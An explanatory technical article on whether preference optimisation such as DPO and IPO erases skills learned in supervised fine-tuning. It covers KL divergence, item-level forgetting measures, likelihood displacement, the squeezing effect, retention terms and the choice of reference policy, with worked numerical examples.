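# Does preference optimisation erase capabilities learned in earlier fine-tuning?

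## The training stages and what it means to lose a capability

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers take pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and adjust the model to favour the better one. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, including worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Both stages change the same numbers, the model's weights, and none are reserved for what the model learned in SFT, so preference optimisation can damage those capabilities. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether the damage lasts.

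### The usual order of training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining sets those probabilities using a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but often needs a carefully written prompt to answer a plain question.

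In SFT, the next stage, developers collect requests with good answers and raise the probability of each answer token, given the request and the tokens before it. Reasoning distillation is SFT on the worked reasoning of a stronger model. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes each training example for reasoning as a question, an expert reasoning trace and a final answer, with a single objective covering the trace and the answer. This trains the model to reproduce the trace token by token, even if it could have reached the answer another way.

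Each training example in preference optimisation contains a request, a chosen response and a rejected response, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model with a single loss computed from the probabilities it gives the two responses.

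Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. The table shows what one item might look like at each stage, for the question "Pens come in packs of 12. A school needs 100 pens. How many packs must it buy?"

| Stage | What the item adds to the question | Example |
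|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | An answer to reproduce | "The school must buy 9 packs." |
| Reasoning distillation | A stronger model's reasoning trace and its answer | "100 ÷ 12 is about 8.3. Eight packs hold only 96 pens, so the school needs one more. Answer: 9" |
| Preference optimisation | A chosen and a rejected response | Chosen: the trace above. Rejected: "100 ÷ 12 is about 8.3, which rounds to 8. Answer: 8" |
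| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | An answer that a program can check | "9" |

A preference pair shows only that one response was preferred to another, so the chosen response may still be poor or even incorrect. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training (all training after pretraining), the researcher Nathan Lambert describes SFT as often teaching a model to repeat specific token sequences, and preference tuning as using contrasts between responses to modify whole responses.

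Developers have ordered the training stages in different ways. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts with InstructGPT, the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared, which used SFT on about 10,000 examples, then trained a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning against it. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues kept that order for Olmo 3's reasoning models. In *Apertus 1.5*, which describes a pair of open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) instead ran reinforcement learning before DPO, so the preference stage could disturb the results of two earlier stages. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, large-scale reinforcement learning, more SFT and then more reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train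 a set of specialist models and distil them into one. A finding about SFT followed by DPO is therefore directly relevant to many open models, but only loosely relevant to systems trained differently.

### KL divergence

Developers want preference optimisation to change some behaviour and leave the rest alone, so they need a measure of how far the model has moved. The usual measure is KL divergence. Let p be the model in training and q the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. For a given request,

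KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words, it is the average, over responses that the new model would write, of how much more probable each has become on a logarithmic scale. Nobody can add up every possible response. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, shows the practical shortcut: sample responses from p, score them under both models, and subtract one log-probability from the other.

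For example, a request might have only two possible responses. If the reference policy gives each a probability of 50% and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence between two identical models is zero. It also depends on direction, so swapping p and q gives about 0.51 for the same pair of models.

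RLHF maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β keeps the model closer to that policy. DPO builds the same constraint into its loss through the reference policy. But the size of the divergence doesn't show how much capability the model has lost. A model that starts opening every response with a greeting has diverged without losing any arithmetic ability, while a change in a handful of tokens can ruin a proof and barely change the average divergence.

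### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Forgetting, in the narrow sense, means that later training makes a model worse at something it could do before. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen described "catastrophic interference", in which training a small neural network on a second task wiped out its performance on the first. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, counting any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability. A model that still solves every old problem but now rambles has forgotten something under the wider definition, but not under the narrow one.

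The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers train it to be preferred, helpful or safe. InstructGPT, an early example, became worse on public language benchmarks, and Lambert recounts that its developers mixed pretraining text back into the last training stage to recover the lost performance. Forgetting is a broader term that also covers capabilities a model loses when developers teach it medicine or a new programming language.

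### What a lower score can mean

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of problems after reasoning distillation and 60% after preference optimisation. It may no longer be able to solve some of the problems, whatever the prompt. It may still be able to solve them but no longer do so by default, perhaps because it now tends to give short responses and skip the working. Or it may solve them but give the answers in a form that the grading program does not recognise.

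The last possibility is the easiest to check, and it is common. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after some stage of training. The prompt asked for a last line of the form "Answer: B". When the options were numbers, some models with heavy training on code gave the number instead of the letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. In a separate test with a chat-style prompt, models specialised for a domain such as code appeared to have forgotten a great deal, but much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

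Default behaviour can change just as dramatically. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) took a chat model that scored 100% on a safety test and trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its score fell to zero. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem far too few to reteach what the model had learned from extensive safety training, so most of it must have survived.

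Reasoning can also be tested statistically, by letting the model try a problem more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability m, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^k. When m falls from 50% to 5%, the capability looks almost entirely lost on a single attempt. But the model can still solve the problem, and with 64 attempts it has about a 96% chance of doing so at least once.

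True inability is the hardest of the three to establish, because no one can try every prompt. Researchers usually retrain the model briefly instead and check whether the ability returns. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a small model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, so the retraining could not have taught the tested answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from those first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of training, which shows that the model still held nearly all of the facts it had seemed to lose.

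That logic is weaker for reasoning. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen from other people's birthdays, but it can learn a method of solving equations from scratch with a few hundred examples. If it quickly recovers a reasoning skill, the skill may have survived, or it may only be easy to relearn.

The same training run can also both hide and erase knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then only on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined. A researcher who measured accuracy only at its lowest point would have concluded that the facts were gone.

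### Counting losses item by item

A change in average accuracy can hide losses, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same questions before and after training. They call the share of questions that went from right to wrong "forgetting" and the share that went from wrong to right "backward transfer". The change in average accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

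Here is an invented test of 1,000 questions with four options each:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 600 | 100 |
| **Wrong before training** | 140 | 160 |

The score rises from 70% to 74%, but the model now misses 100 questions it used to answer correctly.

Some of those 100 were lucky guesses to begin with. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options, so that with four options each lucky guess goes with three misses. The 300 wrong answers before training then imply about 100 lucky ones, and the model really knew 600 answers, not 700. After training it gets 26% of all questions wrong. If the lucky guesses go wrong at that same rate, chance accounts for 26 of the 100 losses, leaving 74. In general the correction to subtract, as a share of all questions, is

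(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1).

The correction happens to be the same for gains, which fall from 140 to 114. Corrected forgetting is 7.4% of the test, or about one in eight of the answers the model had learned. In the 2026 conference version of the study, forgetting of 10% to 20% counts as moderate and anything below that as low.

The correction is probably too small. It assumes that lucky guesses turn wrong at the average error rate for the whole test, but a model finds the questions it guesses at harder than average. If a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test, guesses afresh at the rest, and takes the test twice with no training in between, chance alone turns 40% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5%, of its answers from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 3% (10% lucky guesses × a 30% error rate), which leaves 4.5% apparent forgetting in a model that has not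 changed. Testing the unchanged model twice would measure this noise directly. Harmon and colleagues recommend averaging over several random seeds, and warn that even corrected forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

Subject to those cautions, the method finds losses that averages miss. When the team compared the general model Qwen2.5 with its coding version, the difference in average scores showed little forgetting, but the item counts showed a moderate amount. Across the whole sample, instruction tuning and reasoning training mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, with large gains in mathematics. However, the team compared finished models with their starting points, so the results can't separate the effect of any preference stage from the effects of whatever else the developers did.

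Mathematics problems with open answers leave little room for guessing, but a model can still solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) therefore use repeated attempts to estimate the probability of success on each problem at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The net gain is the rise to each problem's best level so far, minus whatever the model has since lost from that level. In one of their SFT runs, on programming problems, a small Llama model gained 41.8 points and lost 12.4, so its average rose by 29.4 points.

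### Three views of the preference stage

On the first view, preference optimisation erases some earlier skills by overwriting part of what SFT put into the weights.

On the second, earlier skills come through the preference stage largely intact, and the stage can even repair damage that SFT itself had caused.

On the third view, the skills remain in the weights but preference optimisation steers the model away from using them, so a different prompt or a little retraining can get the model to use them again.

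## How direct preference optimisation changes a model

Whether preference optimisation erases, keeps or redirects an earlier skill depends partly on what its loss controls. For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's has changed from the reference policy. It doesn't fix the probability of either response, and it has no term for any other output. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely, and it can change behaviour on prompts outside the preference data.

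### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective. As before, p is the model in training and q the reference policy. If r(y) is the reward for response y to a given request, the aim is to find the p that maximises

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ].

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation problem, and both sums then fit inside one logarithm:

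minimise Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / ( q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

This is almost a KL divergence between p and a reweighted reference policy, in which a factor of exp(r(y)/β) multiplies the probability of each response. The reweighted values don't add up to 1, however, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β), solves the problem and changes the objective only by a constant that doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, so the best model is

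p\*(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(y) = β · log [ p\*(y) / q(y) ] + β · log Z.

They then put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. In that model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z, so the subtraction removes it. With the model in training in place of p\*, what remains is the reward margin:

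m = β · log [ p(chosen) / q(chosen) ] − β · log [ p(rejected) / q(rejected) ].

DPO trains the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs. Computing the loss for a pair requires only four numbers: the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model and under the reference policy. Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code in *Lecture 6*. When training starts from the reference policy, the margin m is initially zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

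Cancelling Z makes DPO practical but also narrows what the training signal covers. The DPO loss depends only on the two responses in each pair, whereas in the RLHF objective every response the model might write affects the average reward and the KL divergence.

### The gradient

For each pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected) ],

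where ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The bracket contains a push up on the chosen response and an equally weighted push down on the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales both. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, approaches 1 when the rejected response has gained heavily on the chosen one, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without this factor and found that it could make the model's text degenerate.

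At β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor shrinks slowly. It falls to 0.1 only when the margin reaches about 2.2, and by then the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. A relative shift of about 11% per token over 200 tokens is enough to produce this, since the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. Because the factor shrinks so slowly, training keeps pushing down responses that the model would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, identifies these "easy negatives" as a source of instability, because the shrinking factor often fails to suppress the push on them.

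### An example with three answers

Suppose a request has only three possible answers: the chosen one, the rejected one and a third that appears in no preference pair. The table shows the reference policy and two models that DPO might produce from it with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Other | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 0.585 |
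| Model B | 0.657 | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.585 |

In model A, the log-probability of the chosen answer has changed by log(0.20/0.30) = −0.405 and that of the rejected answer by log(0.02/0.30) = −2.708. The difference is 2.303, so the margin is 0.230 and the loss is −log σ(0.230) = 0.585. The loss has fallen even though the chosen answer has lost a third of its probability. The chosen and rejected answers have together lost 0.38 of probability, all of which has gone to the third answer, which was not part of any comparison.

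Model B has the same loss because its chosen answer is also ten times as likely as its rejected one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case for a related loss it introduces. With three possible answers and data on only two of them, infinitely many models minimise the loss, and they differ in how much probability they give the third.

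DPO implicitly defines a reward, β · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]. For model A, this reward is −0.041 for the chosen answer, −0.271 for the rejected one and +0.067 for the other, untested answer. Oddly, the untested answer therefore has a higher implicit reward than the one that people preferred.

The loss permits model A, but that doesn't explain why training would produce it. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total. If training could adjust the three scores independently, the DPO gradient would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Training would then produce exactly model B. In a real model, the scores all depend on shared weights, so raising one and lowering another also changes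 the rest.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the outcome in model A, where the preference loss falls but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

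Their simplest experiments used a single prompt, in which the model had to agree or disagree with a statement using one token. After a short round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on that prompt alone. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability.

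This results from how the model computes its scores. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by multiplying this list with the token's own list, its unembedding. The scores of tokens with similar unembeddings therefore tend to rise and fall together. Suppose unembeddings had two coordinates, one for negativity and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes the score of "No" back up, so displacement occurs only when the change in the hidden embedding has the larger effect.

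For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position in response y,

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖².

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen one. The researchers tested this by sorting a standard preference dataset by score and running DPO on subsets of 512 pairs. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. On pairs with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely, so DPO does not always cause displacement.

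Razin and colleagues also sorted pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and found that it did not predict displacement. Reasoning data is therefore not necessarily riskier just because correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem often share most of their steps. In high-scoring pairs, however, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, which could matter for datasets that pair concise solutions with rambling ones.

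Direct preference optimisation can also weaken a behaviour that the preference data was supposed to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

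*MaPPO* (2025) gives a more general argument for why the chosen response should lose probability, which it attributes to later work by Rafailov and others. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, the change in log-probability equals −KL(q ‖ p), which is never positive. An individual response can still gain probability, so the conclusion *MaPPO* reports, that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely, is too strong. In model B, the average change is −0.37, but the chosen answer more than doubles in probability. The argument does hold when chosen responses are typical of what the reference policy writes, for example because developers have just used those same responses for SFT. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for DPO on solutions to arithmetic word problems, where the chosen solutions lost probability,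 especially when the model had first gone through SFT on them.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the fall to the downward push on the rejected response. Pushing down text that is already unlikely concentrates probability on whatever was most likely before, which they call the squeezing effect. Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains this through the softmax. Pushing down one token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so a token at 90% gains far more than one at 2%. The softmax then divides by a larger total, and the less likely tokens lose probability even though their scores have risen slightly.

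The table shows this calculation for four possible next tokens and a single update, applied directly to the scores with a step size of 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.5% |
| B | 7% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| C | 2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, the least likely token, more than halves the probability of B and C, which the update didn't target, whereas pushing down A spreads its lost probability among the alternatives. Ren argues that this is one reason DPO tends to work better on-policy. A model's own rejected responses consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so pushing them down causes less squeezing.

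However, DPO pairs every push down with a push up. If both apply to the same context with the same strength, the terms that cause squeezing cancel exactly. This is why the three-answer example led to model B when training could adjust the scores independently. Ren acknowledges this, and credits Razin and colleagues with pointing out that a one-step analysis cannot explain the whole process. He argues that the contexts soon differ. If the chosen response begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the pushes can cancel fully only at the first token, where the model predicts both responses from the same prompt. As the responses diverge, the model predicts from increasingly different text, so the cancellation weakens and squeezing builds up along the sequence.

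Ren tested this on a toy model that predicted each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random training sequences. Updates that only raised token probabilities made the model's predictions flatter. Equal numbers of updates that raised and lowered them made the predictions more peaked, so the two kinds did not cancel over a whole sequence. He then tracked a language model during DPO. The chosen responses eventually lost probability. Responses unrelated to the training data also lost probability, much faster than during SFT at the same learning rate. The lost probability went to the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response.

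Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report results for Pythia-410M, a small model trained on a public set of conversations. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90, rejected responses by 26.35 and unrelated responses by 27.55, and raised that of the most likely tokens by 5.85. The unrelated responses fell about as much as the rejected ones, although nobody had marked them as bad. For a 100-token response, a drop of 11.90 makes each token about 11% less likely on average.

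These measurements show that DPO changes the probability of far more text than the pairs it trains on, but they don't measure skill. Some of the unrelated sequences in Ren's experiments were scrambled words, and a model loses nothing useful when it becomes less likely to write them. Squeezing makes the most likely token even more likely. If that token already belongs to a correct solution at every step, this does no harm to a single attempt, though it leaves less variety across repeated attempts. The risk is greater when the most likely continuation is a wrong step or a repeated phrase, and Ren found that long DPO runs made models more prone to repeating themselves. Both sets of experiments also used several passes over the data, which gives the effect time to build up.

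### How an update reaches other prompts

A preference pair about the tone of an email can alter how a model solves equations, because the same weights produce both. For a small training step on the pair (chosen, rejected) for prompt x, the effect on any response y′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · ∇ log p(y′ | x′) · [ ∇ log p(chosen | x) − ∇ log p(rejected | x) ],

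where η is the learning rate and the dot between the gradients is an inner product, which measures how far two directions agree. If the update moves the weights in a direction that also favours y′, the response becomes more likely. If the two directions conflict, it becomes less likely, and if they are at right angles, it hardly changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses this approach to study models that refuse harmless requests, splits the effect into three factors: how the update changes the scores on the training prompt, how far the scores on the two prompts depend on the same weights, and how changes in score translate into changes in probability.

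The topics of two prompts are only a rough guide to how much training on one affects responses to the other. If people consistently chose the shorter draft in a set of preference pairs about emails, training on those pairs would raise the probability of ending a response early. If the weights that produce this effect also influence when a mathematical solution ends, the model may start to skip its final check. It would then score lower on mathematics even if the weights that carry out the arithmetic had barely changed. Other preference pairs might change the arithmetic weights directly. The formula predicts changes in the probability of particular text, so it cannot distinguish these two cases or show whether the model could still solve the problem with a different prompt.

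One pair usually has a tiny effect on a distant prompt, so the outcome depends on whether the effects of many pairs add up or cancel. If 10,000 pairs each change the log-probability of a particular reasoning step by 0.0001 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 0.01. If they are all downwards, the total is −1, and the step loses 63% of its probability. Ren gives this kind of explanation for why chosen responses eventually become less likely. Training on a response's own pair has a strong but local effect, while the squeezing caused by thousands of other rejected responses is weak but nearly always acts in the same direction. How far the squeezing spreads depends on how severe it is, how similarly the model processes the two contexts, and how likely the affected response was to begin with.

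The effects of SFT updates spread in the same way. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain a type of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. Unlike DPO, though, SFT only pushes up the probability of training answers and doesn't also push down the probability of rejected ones.

### IPO's bound on the margin

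One way to limit these effects is to stop the margin from growing indefinitely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that most datasets record a single judgement per pair, so the chosen response appears to win 100% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the tie to the reference policy has no effect on that response. In practice, training ends long before this point, but a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss. They argue that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

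Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

( log [ p(chosen) / q(chosen) ] − log [ p(rejected) / q(rejected) ] − 1/(2β) )².

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap is 5, so the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one should rise by a factor of about 148. If it rises further, the gradient reverses and narrows the gap. When two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one is always preferred, DPO moves their probabilities towards 100% and 0% for every β, while IPO with β = 1 settles at 62% and 38%.

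*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) stresses that IPO's target is relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a 148-fold increase in the chosen response's relative likelihood still leaves the rejected response more likely.

The bound also applies only to the gap between the two responses, so the probabilities of both can still fall. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well as DPO. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests, IPO greatly reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Chosen responses lost 0.95 in log-probability with IPO, compared with 11.90 with DPO, and unrelated responses lost 7.82, compared with 27.55. Mouiche and Bahi's own method keeps the DPO loss but weakens the push on a rejected response once its probability is low. With this method, chosen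 responses gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost 1.42.

Ren proposes changing the preceding stage instead, by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO begins. In his tests, models trained this way were worse before DPO but won more comparisons after several passes. Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M and found no benefit for the chosen responses, which lost 12.20, slightly more than with DPO alone.

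### The retention term

A more common remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. In the version that Pang and colleagues use, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(m) − α · log p(chosen) / length(chosen),

where α sets the strength of the retention term and the length is in tokens. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets this as minimising the DPO loss subject to a constraint on the likelihood of the chosen response. The DPO part widens the gap, while the added term keeps the chosen response from sinking.

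In the three-answer example, with α = 1 and answers one token long, the reference policy has a combined loss of 0.693 + 1.204 = 1.897. Model A's loss is higher, at 0.585 + 1.609 = 2.194, and Model B's is lower, at 0.585 + 0.420 = 1.005. Both models have the same DPO loss, so only the retention term distinguishes them.

The retention term has a weaker effect on long responses because it is divided by their length. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With α = 1, the retention term adds 1/200, or 0.005, for a solution of 200 tokens, and only 0.0002 for a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens. Unlike the DPO push, it doesn't fade as the margin grows, so its relative influence increases during training. Pang and colleagues set α to 1 and found that the log-probability of chosen solutions rose with the term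 and fell without it. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems was also higher with the term.

In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding the term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals more than adding the term did.

The retention term acts directly only on the chosen responses in the preference data. It doesn't determine which other responses lose probability as the chosen one gains, and it has no direct effect on prompts outside the dataset. If the preference data contains reasoning traces like those the model learned from, the term keeps training the model to write them. If the data contains only everyday chat, the term can protect distilled reasoning only through shared weights. Because the weights are shared, training on short, direct chat responses may even make the model answer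 briefly on problems that need long working.

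## Why the reference policy is usually held fixed

Besides a retention term, the main restraint on DPO is its reference policy. Freezing the reference keeps the loss simple, so that it takes little compute and measures every change from the fine-tuned model. Some methods instead update the reference during training, use a different model as the reference, or drop it altogether. Their results help show how much freezing the reference protects earlier skills.

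### What a frozen reference provides

The derivation of the DPO loss treats the reference policy q as a constant. Its formula for the best model holds for one particular q, so replacing q halfway through training changes the solution. Using several references at once also needs a new derivation. In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2024) penalise divergence from each of several models and solve a simplified version of the problem, in which a weighted harmonic mean of the references replaces q. An exact solution also exists, although they consider it difficult. A weighted sum of KL penalties differs only by a constant from a single penalty towards the references' weighted geometric mean, so that mean can replace q exactly.

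Le and colleagues also warn that training can become unstable when the reference is very different from the model being trained, so they clip the probabilities from the extra references to a range around those of the original one. Ordinary DPO avoids this problem at the start of training because the model and the reference are identical at that point.

A frozen reference also saves memory. Its log-probability for a given response never changes, so developers can compute it once, store it and unload the reference model. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that many DPO studies use, has about 61,000 training pairs, so developers would store about 122,000 numbers, one per response. Keeping an 8-billion-weight reference model in memory would take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

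The reference is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero at the start of DPO, including the worked solutions that the model learned in SFT. Any later rise or fall in that reward reflects a departure from the fine-tuned model. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference as a trade-off. Staying close to the original model limits forgetting on tasks outside the training data, while moving further away improves results on the tasks in it.

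### A reference that always equals the current model

Suppose developers copied the current model into the reference after every training step. Each response would then have the same probability under both, so the margin would be

m = β · log 1 − β · log 1 = 0

at every step, and the loss would stay at log 2. The model would still change, because the gradient calculation treats the reference as a constant. The update for each pair would be

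(β/2) · [ ∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected) ].

With a frozen reference, the weight on this push starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. If the reference were always the current policy, the weight would stay at one half, so a pair whose chosen response is already a billion times as likely as the rejected one would get the same weight as a new pair. This amounts to minimising −(β/2) · log [ p(chosen) / p(rejected) ], which has no minimum. β would only scale the gradient and would no longer control how far the policy moves from a reference. Adam, a common optimiser, largely cancels out constant scaling, so with Adam the choice of β would hardly matter.

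Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) came close to this extreme in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, which tested references that move during training. Training and text generation became unstable when they moved the reference's weights nine-tenths of the way to the current model's at every step, or when they copied the model into the reference more often than every 16 steps.

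### Repeated rounds with the same reward

Less frequent updates have an exact interpretation under idealised conditions. Suppose each round of training solves the RLHF objective perfectly, with the same reward r and the same β, and then passes its model on as the next reference. Using ∝ for "proportional to", the first two rounds give

p₁(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

p₂(y) ∝ p₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ q(y) · exp(2r(y)/β).

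Each round multiplies in the same factor again, so after K rounds

p_K(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β) = q(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/K) ).

Updating the reference after each of K rounds gives exactly the same solution as one round that starts from the original reference and uses β/K. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.2, the better response's probability relative to the worse one grows by a factor of 7.4 after one round and about 403 after three, the same as after one round with β = 0.033. Updating the reference therefore weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model, even though β stays the same.

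*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) both derive this result for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The latter distinguishes extra rounds from extra passes over stored data. Each new round uses responses written by the improved model from the previous round, so later data contains more high-reward responses.

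In this idealised setting, updating the reference policy does not harm skills that don't affect the reward. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the model's behaviour on that prompt stays the same after any number of rounds.

In real training, updates to shared weights can accidentally make a correct solution less likely, even if it earns the same reward as the alternatives. Suppose this reduces the solution's probability by 10% each round. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty in RLHF pushes back against that loss, provided the training prompts include such problems. If the reference is updated every round, the penalty is measured from the already reduced probability, and after five rounds the solution has only 59% of its original probability.

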